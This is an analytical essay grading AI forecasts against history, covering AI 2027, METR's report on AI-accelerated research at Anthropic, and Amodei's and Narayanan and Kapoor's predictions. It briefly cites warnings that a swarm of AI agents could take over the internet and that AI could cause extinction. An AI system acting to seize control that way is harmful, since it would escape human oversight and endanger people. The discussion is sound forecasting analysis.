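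Some of the "actual" values are also the graders' own estimates. The project estimated that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace. In a reply to a review at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was so low mainly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 during 2025, but the graders later decide that it rose from 1.0 to 1.24. Uplift then grew by 0.24, more than the predicted 0.2, but measured from the original starting point it grew by only 0.04, which is 20% of the predicted pace. A grader at the AI Futures Project pointed out that a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down had not yet appeared when they published the scenario.

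The project also marked most of its qualitative predictions as on pace. Some of these were easy, as the project acknowledges for its prediction about the written rules that companies train their models to follow, which already existed in April 2025. It marked one clear miss, the scenario's prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead. The real leader among American companies was at most about two months ahead.

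No outsider seems to have rescored the whole scenario, and the Second Thoughts review took at least its revenue figure from the project's own scores. An outsider could also compare the scenario's accuracy with that of a simple extension of early 2025 trends. A good score for 2025 is weak evidence for a takeoff in 2027, the claim that made the scenario famous.

Other reviews of forecasts about recent AI progress seem to conflict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026. Only the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* lists similar failures, including a 60% forecast that an OpenAI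 model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. Yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, experts and the public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

Much of the conflict comes from whose forecasts they graded. The Ledger collects the loudest claims, many of them from company leaders, and marks each against its deadline. Todd agrees that the leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly, because what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months. A strict grader counts anything later than six months as a miss, though the leader may still have been closer than someone who expected five years.

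The period matters too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters overestimated that year's benchmark scores. For instance, they expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual best was 81%. Todd's period also includes most of 2026, when progress was faster.

### Where the forecasts stood in November 2026

Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The forecast relied mainly on time horizons, which measure the length of task AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes people. By August, the team admitted in *Q2.5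 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, and it had begun to use revenue and programmers' productivity as well.

On 5 November 2026, the research organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after eleven weeks studying the leading AI company from the inside. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own index of benchmark scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

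Five days later came Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly what METR's figures imply:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

They estimated that this put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This meant AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it entirely for research than keep the world's best human team without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

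This is a large change to base on one report about one company. METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only 1.24. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research could speed progress up further. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

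The team's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. To update it, the team kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This procedure is right if the estimate is right, but if the estimate is too high, it keeps the model's most extreme futures for no good reason. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but most of them also used data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

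Not everyone followed them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and wrote that people surprised by METR's report should have changed their forecasts months earlier. By contrast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's reply to the scenario, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's findings make this look doubtful, though that depends on what "meaningfully" means.

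### 2027 or 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a much later median date for AGI, 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the definitions. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A superhuman AI researcher might fall well short of that, because it could be brilliant at designing AI models but mediocre at law.

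But the AI Futures Project also makes forecasts for AI that can automate all white-collar work and outdo the best experts at virtually everything, a standard at least as demanding as the panel's definition. Its members give this a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028. So on nearly the same question, they see about an even chance within fourteen months, while the panel's median is more than twenty years away.

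The panel's date is even later than it looks, because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute's median expert gave that an 80% chance, so a 50% chance by 2050 under that condition is only about a 40% chance overall (0.8 × 0.5).

Differences in definition therefore explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but most of it remains. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report, and its members could allow for the possibility that someone would slow development down. Some of the rest may come from how people answer such questions. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers, the median date by which machines would be able to do every task was 2042, but the median for every occupation was 2098. The two descriptions mean almost the same thing, so the 56-year difference shows that the researchers didn't have firm beliefs about the date.

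The largest real disagreement seems to be about what happens after companies automate AI research. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to improve AI so quickly that it can soon do the remaining kinds of office work too. Someone who thinks each profession will need years of its own data and testing will give a much later date for that work, even if they agree on when AI research will be automated.

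It may be hard to decide who was right about 2027. No company is likely to prove that it would rather fire all its researchers than do without AI, and the best evidence will be inside companies that have reasons to keep it secret. In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions for the next twelve months in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". That prediction is even harder to grade because, as Lee points out, Benaich did not define AGI.

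## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main forecasts from the eight groups. The last column is a judgement, and historians would dispute some of the entries.

| Central claim | Date | Method | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, Owen and Cabet: people will live and work happily in model communities | by 1840 | theories of human nature | most closed within a few years | little capital, and members were free to leave |
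| Bakunin: a workers' state will create a new privileged class | 1873 | incentives of officials | right about Soviet Russia, wrong about elected socialist parties | Soviet officials faced no rivals |
| Marx: industrial workers will make a revolution, and the state will then lose its purpose | 1874–1881 | theory of history | no industrial country had the revolution he expected | too few earlier transitions to learn from |
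| Richter: a socialist state will lock its people in and soon fall | 1891 | incentives of workers | right about the border, wrong about the fall | he underestimated force |
| Lenin: the state will begin to wither at once | 1917 | belief that administration had become simple | government staff roughly quadrupled by 1921 | the state took on far more work |
| Keynes: incomes will rise four to eight times in a century | 1930 | compound growth | Britain got there about twenty years early | growth sped up |
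| Keynes: people will work fifteen hours a week | 1930 | belief that people would soon have enough | about 35 hours in Britain in 2011 | people kept wanting more |
| Ad Hoc Committee: almost no new private jobs | 1964 | recent figures on output and jobs | private jobs more than doubled by 2000 | demand recovered, and machines could do only some work |
| British planners: bombing will kill 600,000 in sixty days | 1937 | casualties per ton in 1917–18 | about 60,000 killed in the whole war | multiplier far too high |
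| US Atomic Energy Commission: 825 to 1,500 GW of reactors by 2000 | 1972 | trend in electricity demand | about 98 GW | demand slowed and reactors cost too much |
| Snow: without an agreement, a nuclear bomb will certainly go off within ten years | 1960 | growing number of weapons | no such explosion, though governments signed a treaty | he treated an unknown risk as a certainty |
| Kennedy: perhaps 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s | 1963 | spread of the ability to build a bomb | about seven by 1975 | treaties, alliances and lack of interest |
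| Malthus: population growth will keep most people poor | 1798 | doubling set against steady addition | British real wages roughly doubled in the next century | coal, imported food and smaller families |
| Ehrlich: hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | 1968 | population trend | famines killed a few million | new wheat and rice |
| *The Limits to Growth*: unchanged growth will reach its limits by 2072 | 1972 | computer model | not yet due | |
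| Molina and Rowland: chlorofluorocarbons will damage the ozone layer | 1974 | chemistry | right, and governments then stopped most of the harm | known mechanism, and a treaty |
| Kahn and Wiener: a hundred innovations by 2000 | 1967 | expert judgement | about 45% right | steady trends lasted mainly in electronics |
| Turing: programs will often pass for human in a short conversation | 1950 | estimate of the memory needed | about 25 years late | it took far more memory than he thought |
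| Simon and Newell: a computer will be chess champion within ten years | 1957 | success of early programs | 30 years late | computers were far too slow |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence by the end of 2027 | 2025 | extended trends | not yet due | |

### Machines and the people who use them

Many writers conclude from old forecasts that new capabilities are easier to predict than their consequences. Keynes, for example, correctly predicted how much people could produce but not how much they would work. Wells foresaw atomic engines but wrongly thought they would ruin the coal industry.

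Several other forecasters don't fit this pattern. Simon was far off about chess but fairly accurate about employment. Ehrlich's worst mistake was about capability, because he thought farmers could not grow enough food. Bakunin predicted a social consequence of revolution, and in Russia he was right.

The best figures come from the scored predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and they do not show that a technology's social effects are harder to predict than the technology itself. The three writers were right in 51% of their purely technological predictions and in 35% of those about how a technology would affect society. But predictions about effects often fail just because the technology never arrives. If every such prediction had depended on a technology with a 51% chance of arriving, the writers would have been right about the social effects 69% of the time when the technology did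 arrive (0.35 ÷ 0.51), and the technology would have been the harder part to predict. That assumption is too strong, because some of the technologies already existed, but it shows that technologies failing to arrive could explain the gap.

The field of technology seems to matter more. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) found that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were far more accurate in computers and communications than in other fields. According to *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), which looks at the same period, someone who projected past rates of change forward from 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Steady trends like those in computing help forecasters, and they are more common in machines than in societies.

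### What forecasters held fixed

Forecasters often extend one trend without allowing for how people will react to it. Ehrlich did not account for better seed, and the reactor planners did not account for customers using less electricity when it became expensive. EUISS gives the example of a 1983 article, according to which paid work among married American women was growing fast enough to match the married men's rate of 97.1% within fifteen years. The rise, which Keynes had not foreseen, levelled off far below that rate.

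But Fourier, Morris and Lenin, along with Keynes when he wrote about leisure, made the opposite mistake of expecting people to change more than they did. Roughly speaking, the pessimists assumed that people would carry on as before while a danger grew, and the optimists expected them to adjust soon to better conditions. The British psychiatrists of 1938 were an exception because they were pessimists but expected bombing to change people far more than it did.

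Adaptation does not always make things better either. Richter thought slack work would bring down a socialist state, but the Soviet government responded to it with harsher punishments. Nuclear powers responded to one another's missiles by keeping their own ready to launch within minutes.

Adaptations that forecasters missed are easy to identify in hindsight. To predict one, a forecaster has to say who will adapt, what they will gain and whether they have time. By these criteria, it was reasonable to expect Indian farmers to adapt in 1968, but not the makers of chlorofluorocarbons, who had nothing to gain.

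### Numbers from a handful of cases

The British casualty forecast relied on data from about 21 tons of bombs. Malthus took his doubling time from one country, America, and Marx had only one recent change of economic system to study. The forecasters who moved their dates for AI in November 2026 relied heavily on one report about one company.

The Air Staff could have shown how little it knew by using the whole range of figures from the First World War, from 16 to 121 casualties per ton of bombs. For 36,000 tons, that range gives about 580,000 to 4.4 million casualties. Ministers who saw it might have asked where the estimate came from.

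More observations did not always help. Reactor planners had decades of figures showing that American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year, but growth averaged 2.7% from 1973 to 2000. A large set of observations is a poor guide if they all come from a period that is about to end. Ehrlich had good population figures, and the world's population in 1980 was about what they implied. Keynes correctly expected incomes to grow faster than Britain's had before 1914.

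### Incentives and aims

Predictions based on people's incentives were more accurate than those based on an institution's purpose. Bakunin asked what officials would gain from power, and he foresaw the Soviet state much better than Marx, who relied on the purpose of a workers' government. Richter considered the incentives of skilled workers and foresaw that a socialist state would guard its border to keep them from leaving. Nearly all the evidence for this pattern comes from these two cases.

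There are also clear exceptions, because reasoning from incentives goes wrong if the forecaster leaves out an important one. Bakunin expected elected socialists to become despots too, but they did not. Kennedy feared that most countries able to build a nuclear bomb would want one, but many governments decided they were safer without one.

People have also forecast poorly in experiments. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes one in which people imagined themselves as the parties to various conflicts and predicted what those parties would decide. Students at a naval postgraduate school were right 31% of the time and less experienced students 33%, while guessing would have been right 28% of the time. In the thesis *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategy, were right about one time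 in three, no better than experts who used no formal method. But forecasters were right 62% of the time when they had people act out the conflict together and used the result as the forecast.

These experiments were about single decisions in particular disputes, while Bakunin was predicting how thousands of officials would behave over many years. One official's behavior depends a good deal on his character, but if thousands can gain from abusing their posts and nobody can dismiss them, it is fairly safe to predict that many will. Bakunin's failed prediction about elected socialists suggests that a forecaster should also ask who can remove the people in power.

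### From possible to soon

Ben Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that "in every case" prophets of technological doom jump without justification from saying a disaster is possible to saying it is close. Optimists do this too. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes the dream of futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, in which technology mends the world and frees the mind from the body. Kurzweil dated many of his predictions, and most of those for 2019 failed. Leopold reports that Marx and Engels similarly criticized the utopian socialists for supposing that a genius could have discovered the right design for society at any time and that people could then adopt it quickly and easily.

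Hubert Dreyfus gave one reason the early AI researchers made this mistake. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes his remark that their field showed a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". A first success proves that something can be done, but the remaining steps may be much harder.

Landau-Taylor's "every case" goes too far, though. *The Limits to Growth* allowed a hundred years for its main forecast. Other people have thought a development was remote or impossible when it was near. Rutherford dismissed atomic power nine years before the first controlled chain reaction, and Piet Hut thought a computer might need a hundred years to win at Go, but it took nineteen.

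Landau-Taylor also objects that careful writers add so many qualifications that nobody can prove them wrong. One of his examples is the note in *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was its authors' most likely year for AGI, while their medians ran from 2028 to 2032. These statements are compatible. If someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, the most likely year is 2027, but the total chance does not pass 50% until 2029. Such a forecast can still turn out badly wrong, though many readers will remember only the year in the title.

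Publicity also partly explains the pattern. Landau-Taylor thinks people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it has not arrived within twenty or thirty years. A warning about a danger two centuries away would probably attract few readers, and nobody could check it yet. So near dates are overrepresented among both famous forecasts and failed ones.

### Four differences

Bombers and nuclear reactors already existed when planners made forecasts about them, but Turing and Simon were writing about programs that nobody had built. The two kinds of forecast mostly went wrong in different ways. The British planners expected at least ten times too many deaths, and the range for reactors in 2000 was 8 to 15 times too high. Turing, Simon and Newell were wrong mainly about dates, by 25 or 30 years. Planners can measure an existing machine and multiply the result, which magnifies any error in the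 measurement, while anyone forecasting an unbuilt machine has to guess when people will learn to build it.

Some forecasts could also change what happened. The ozone warning led governments to act, and Kennedy's fears probably helped limit the number of nuclear powers, while Keynes's essay had no obvious effect on working hours. A forecast can even help bring about what it describes, as Wells's novel may have done through Szilard. Landau-Taylor says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to create the companies now building advanced AI. If so, his warnings made the danger arrive sooner. In such cases, a correct date partly reflects the forecast's own influence on events, not just how well the forecaster observed the world.

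The forecasts also have different deadlines. Ehrlich, the British planners, and Kahn and Wiener all named dates that have passed. Keynes's forecast runs to 2030, though a fifteen-hour working week by then is extremely unlikely. *The Limits to Growth* looks ahead to 2072, and Marx gave no date. A tally of failures mostly counts against people who committed to a date, and leaves out vaguer writers who may have understood less. Forecasts that are still open should not count as failures or successes.

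Most of the forecasters in the table expected too much, but Malthus and the superforecasters who were asked about AI expected too little. This imbalance is partly because of how people collect old predictions. EUISS, for example, deliberately leaves out events that forecasters missed, such as Brexit and the attacks of September 2001, where people expected too little. One forecast can also err in both directions. In 1939, British officials prepared for far too many dead and far too few homeless, and both mistakes hurt people who needed help.

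### What eight groups can show

People tend to notice patterns like these five in much the same cases they later offer as evidence, which makes a good fit easy to find. Suppose a worthless pattern has an even chance of fitting any one group. It then has about a 14% chance (37/256) of fitting at least six groups out of eight. If someone tries five unrelated worthless patterns, the chance that at least one fits that well is about 54% (1 − 0.855⁵).

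The eight groups are not fully independent either. Ehrlich revived Malthus's argument, and Lenin was trying to apply Marx's. If Ehrlich and Malthus failed for the same reason, that is weaker evidence of a general pattern than if two unrelated predictions had.

A few cases can still refute a claim about all cases, as Rutherford's mistake does, but they are weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail. Repeated false alarms raise the same problem. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) cites Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make people forgetful, and lists similar fears about printing and the internet. It concludes that these alarms do not disprove the present fear about AI, but that "the base rate is informative". That seems right, but the rate depends on what counts as a false alarm. Few people now memorise long poems, so Socrates was partly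 right about memory, even if readers gained far more than they lost.

### How historical analogies mislead

Political leaders also reason from a few chosen cases. In 1956 Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, argued for military action against Egypt by comparing its leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, with Hitler. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) cites the historian Ernest May's complaint that policymakers seize on the first analogy that comes to mind and don't ask how it might mislead them. The political scientist Robert Jervis added that people "pay more attention to what has happened than to why it happened".

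Errors can also spread from one analogy to the next. According to FPRI (2016), comparisons with the First World War influenced the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, and the Balkans then served as an analogy for Libya in 2011.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), May and Richard Neustadt proposed simple precautions, which Donato summarises in *A Framework for Foresight* (2024). Officials should list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, officials should write down how the two situations are alike and how they differ. May advised further discussion if they could not find at least three similarities and three differences. They should also ask what new evidence would change their minds.

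Suppose that an official in 1975 had wanted to dismiss the ozone warning because Ehrlich's famines were not happening on the scale he had predicted. The two warnings had at least three things in common:

- Both came from scientists.
- Both were about harm from something that was growing.
- Both called for government action.

They also differed in at least three ways:

- Food has a price, which rewards farmers for growing more, but nobody paid for ozone.
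- Molina and Rowland had described a chemical reaction that other scientists could test.
- A few companies made most of the gases, whereas food supplies depend on millions of farmers.

The analogy passes May's test, but it is still a bad one. The cases are alike in who gave the warning and how it sounded, but they differ in whether it was true and what people could do about it. The lists of likenesses and differences help others see this, but someone still has to judge which points matter.

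People's reasons for choosing an analogy also matter. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use analogies to work out what to do, not merely to justify decisions they have already made. Mumford thinks leaders have increasingly used them for justification since 2001. Old forecasts can serve either purpose. Someone who already distrusts warnings will probably think of Ehrlich, while someone who takes them seriously will think of the ozone layer.

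There is some evidence that using analogies more carefully improves forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time. Other experts listed analogies, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to the possible decisions. Forecasts made this way were right 46% of the time. The figure was 60% for experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but those experts may have been better forecasters anyway. Their advantage is also hard to reproduce in forecasts of changes that remake a whole society, because nobody alive has lived through several of them.

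The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has this problem in an extreme form. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some acknowledge that they have only one case, and that nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened if governments had acted differently. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it can show what to avoid. In 1946, for instance, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and one of the works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A diplomat drafting an agreement on AI can learn to avoid terms that a rival would see that way, whether or not AI resembles nuclear weapons.

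## Testing current accounts of a world after advanced AI

People often dismiss forecasts about advanced AI because they sound like older prophecies that failed. In Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that Western publics have wanted stories of technological apocalypse since the First World War, and that the demand is "much greater than the supply". In his account, intellectuals leap from saying that a disaster is possible to saying that it is close, and activists and film-makers then drop the qualifications. When the disaster doesn't happen, people lose interest without deciding that the argument was wrong.

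Landau-Taylor infers the public's demand for apocalypses from the same fears he uses it to explain, which makes his explanation hard to test. He also notes that fears of engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanomachines never became widespread, so demand alone doesn't make a scenario popular. But if he is right, the public will hear many false warnings, which is a good reason not to believe a warning just because it is popular.

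A warning's resemblance to past ones is weaker evidence about whether that particular warning is true, because true warnings also attract activists and lurid films. Suppose someone gives a warning a 10% chance of being true, and that 90% of false warnings and 60% of true ones have the features Landau-Taylor describes. Learning that this warning has them lowers its chance only to about 7%. Landau-Taylor accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

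The verdict also depends on the reference class. Every prediction that civilisation would end has failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be able to write about it. Some of scientists' warnings of serious harm were right, such as those about ozone. Comparing advanced AI to the arrival of a more powerful society, as when Europeans reached the Americas, points to much worse outcomes.

Landau-Taylor's list of failures is open to dispute. He counts global warming as a failed prediction of apocalypse and expects only "moderate problems" from several degrees of warming, a view many climate scientists would reject. Scientific forecasts of warming have done well. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2007 with later temperatures, and 14 matched once they allowed for differences between the projected and actual factors driving warming, such as emissions.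 Nuclear winter is also unsettled. A 2022 study estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, while a Los Alamos team found in 2018 that a smaller war would cool the world very little.

### Rapture and flying saucers

Other critics compare AI forecasts with religious millenarianism, the belief that a sudden event will soon replace this world with a perfect one. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci found that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had the same hopes as ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers, including new bodies and an end to death. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter on Kurzweil, quotes his promise that people will "live as long as we want". It adds that in 2009 he expected technology to be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which did not happen.

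Landau-Taylor sets millenarianism apart because its believers expected utopia rather than destruction, and expected Christ to bring it about. AI fits the religious pattern better than nuclear weapons did, since Eliezer Yudkowsky says he expects superintelligence to bring either extermination or a permanent utopia. But unlike preachers who dated the Last Judgment, AI forecasters can point to partial results, such as programs that have already passed tests their critics thought AI was far from passing.

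Writers who make this comparison often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, about a small group near Chicago that expected a flood in December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. The book reported that believers began to seek converts eagerly after the flood failed to come. Thomas Kelly disputed this in a 2025 article based on Festinger's newly opened papers. He argued that the group had sought converts before the date and broke up soon after it, and that the researchers who joined the group had influenced events. The book is now poor evidence that failed forecasts make believers more fervent.

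In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, complained that some people think about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, rightly calls this an ad hominem attack, since it does not answer those people's arguments. The same complaint could be made about Amodei, who once ended an account of the benefits of AI by calling the prospect "a thing of transcendent beauty".

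### Five questions

A more useful test is to ask the same questions of every account, whether it is hopeful or frightening:

1. Which claims are about capability, which about dates and which about consequences?
2. Which number does the conclusion depend on most?
3. What adaptation does the author leave out, or take for granted?
4. Who would hold power, what would they gain from it, and who could remove them?
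5. What should people be able to see, and by when?

### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described what could happen "if everything goes right". He thought "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Its main consequence would be "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years", including the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of about 150. The essay is partly a scenario, but he called this faster progress in biology his basic prediction.

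The prediction depends on a tenfold increase in the rate of major biological discoveries. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and thinks powerful AI could raise that to ten or more. He notes that scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool, so cleverer researchers might have done it sooner. This is a fair point about CRISPR, but he picked his examples from ideas that worked and does not count the promising ones that clever people pursued for 25 years without success.

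Even a tenfold rate of discovery would not be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei puts the typical time for a drug to get through testing and approval at seven to eight years. Suppose that finding the drug takes another four:

- today: 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 years
- with discovery ten times faster: 0.4 + 7.5 = 7.9 years
- with approval also cut to one year: 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 years

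Faster discovery alone makes drug development only about one and a half times as fast, which leaves time for barely one round of drugs in ten years. In 2024 Amodei thought the whole process could take about a year, citing the Covid vaccines, which won approval in nine months. But the Covid trials were unusually easy. In Pfizer's trial, 170 of some 43,000 volunteers fell ill within about four months, enough to show that the vaccine worked. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to run for years, until the untreated patients decline. Amodei hopes that trials can measure early biological signs of disease instead. He had almost taken for granted that regulators would adapt, but by 2026 he was arguing for reform, warning that without it AI would "simply jam or overload" the approval system.

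Some of his other figures don't reach their conclusions either. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and that reductions of 95% seem possible. At 2% a year, a century of progress would cut the rate by 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) and half a century by 64%. A 95% cut would take 148 years. For sub-Saharan Africa, his "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring income per person from about $2,000 to China's level in five to ten years:

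$2,000 × 1.2⁵ ≈ $5,000

$2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $12,400

China's GDP per person was about $13,000 in 2024, so reaching that level would take the full ten years, and longer if the 20% growth refers to the whole economy and the population keeps growing. Amodei also guesses that about half the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in 1996, but ten years later they were reaching only a little over a quarter of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them.

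He was much less sure about politics. He saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy, and proposed that a coalition of democracies use it to gain military superiority and then share the benefits with countries that joined. He said little about what would stop a government in the coalition from using that advantage against its own citizens. Amodei addresses this risk in the June 2026 essay, warning that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. He wrote in 2024 that nobody had done a good job of envisioning what would replace wages, and took comfort from earlier economic shifts such as that from farming to industry. This resembles Marx's confidence that the necessary institutions would emerge in the course of history, though Amodei has since proposed wage insurance, tax incentives to keep staff and, if necessary, a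 basic income.

The table below lists his dated claims. The claim about jobs dates from 2025, and Storyboard18's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei flags civilisational risks from rapid AI advances* repeats it. The warning about a swarm and his most recent date for curing disease come from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

| Amodei's claim | Made in | Window ends | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | October 2024 | no latest date | he has not said that it has arrived |
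| powerful AI is likely if AI keeps improving with computing power for "a year or two longer" | June 2026 | mid-2028 | open |
| AI could displace up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | 2025 | 2030 | early signs, far below half |
| a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | September 2026 | September 2027 | open |
| AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years | September 2026 | 2036 | open |

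The best early evidence on jobs came from Stanford economists who studied American payroll records. In August 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this relative decline AI caused.

Powerful AI was forecast to be at least one or two years away in October 2024, and still a year or two away in June 2026. The date appears to have receded, though the claim also grew stronger, from "could" to "likely". The window for curing disease is still 2031 to 2036, which matches Amodei's 2024 estimate of 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timetable. The bigger difficulty is that nearly all the claims are only that something "could" happen, so a critic can't mark them wrong when the date passes.

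The fourth question is awkward for Amodei because his own company is part of the answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company can get its rivals to raise their standards to match its own, for instance because recruits prefer it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds everyone up. As a first step towards a speed limit, Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later ones during the first 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly small. If dangerous models are six generations away, as he supposes, the waiting periods add up to 84 days. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei calls the waiting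 period an experiment and wants laws that bind every company, but until governments pass them, Anthropic still has an incentive to keep it short.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but through people's choices and over a long time. Their main prediction is that AI will have large economic and social effects "on the timescale of decades". They distinguish new methods, which can improve quickly, from useful products built on them, which take longer, and from changes in how organisations work, which are slower still.

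Electricity is their main model. American factories could buy electric power starting in the 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of their mechanical power by 1900 and didn't supply half until around 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. They gained much more when they rebuilt the factory around a small motor for each machine. Driverless cars have also spread slowly, because carmakers had to collect years of safety data on public roads.

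Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion depends on their estimate of a delay of decades, which they base on a handful of earlier technologies. A critic can reply that an AI agent able to use a clerk's software, read the clerk's instructions and answer email doesn't require a rebuilt factory. If AI systems can also help to reorganise a company, the delay gets even shorter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what workers know isn't written down, and that someone has to take responsibility for mistakes. Both points are strong for a hospital but much weaker for a software company. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that in four years AI had gone from hardly being able to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But these companies know the technology best and don't need anyone's licence to use it, so other industries will probably be slower.

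In a September 2025 guide to their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics who pointed to the huge number of people using chatbots. They argued that having access to a tool is different from using it well, and that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly any of its free users were using them. The daily share was below 1%, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but it rose to 7% within days in August 2025, when the company released a new model that decided for itself when to reason. The users had learned nothing new, so a supplier can sometimes speed up adoption just by changing a default, which factory owners in 1900 could not do.

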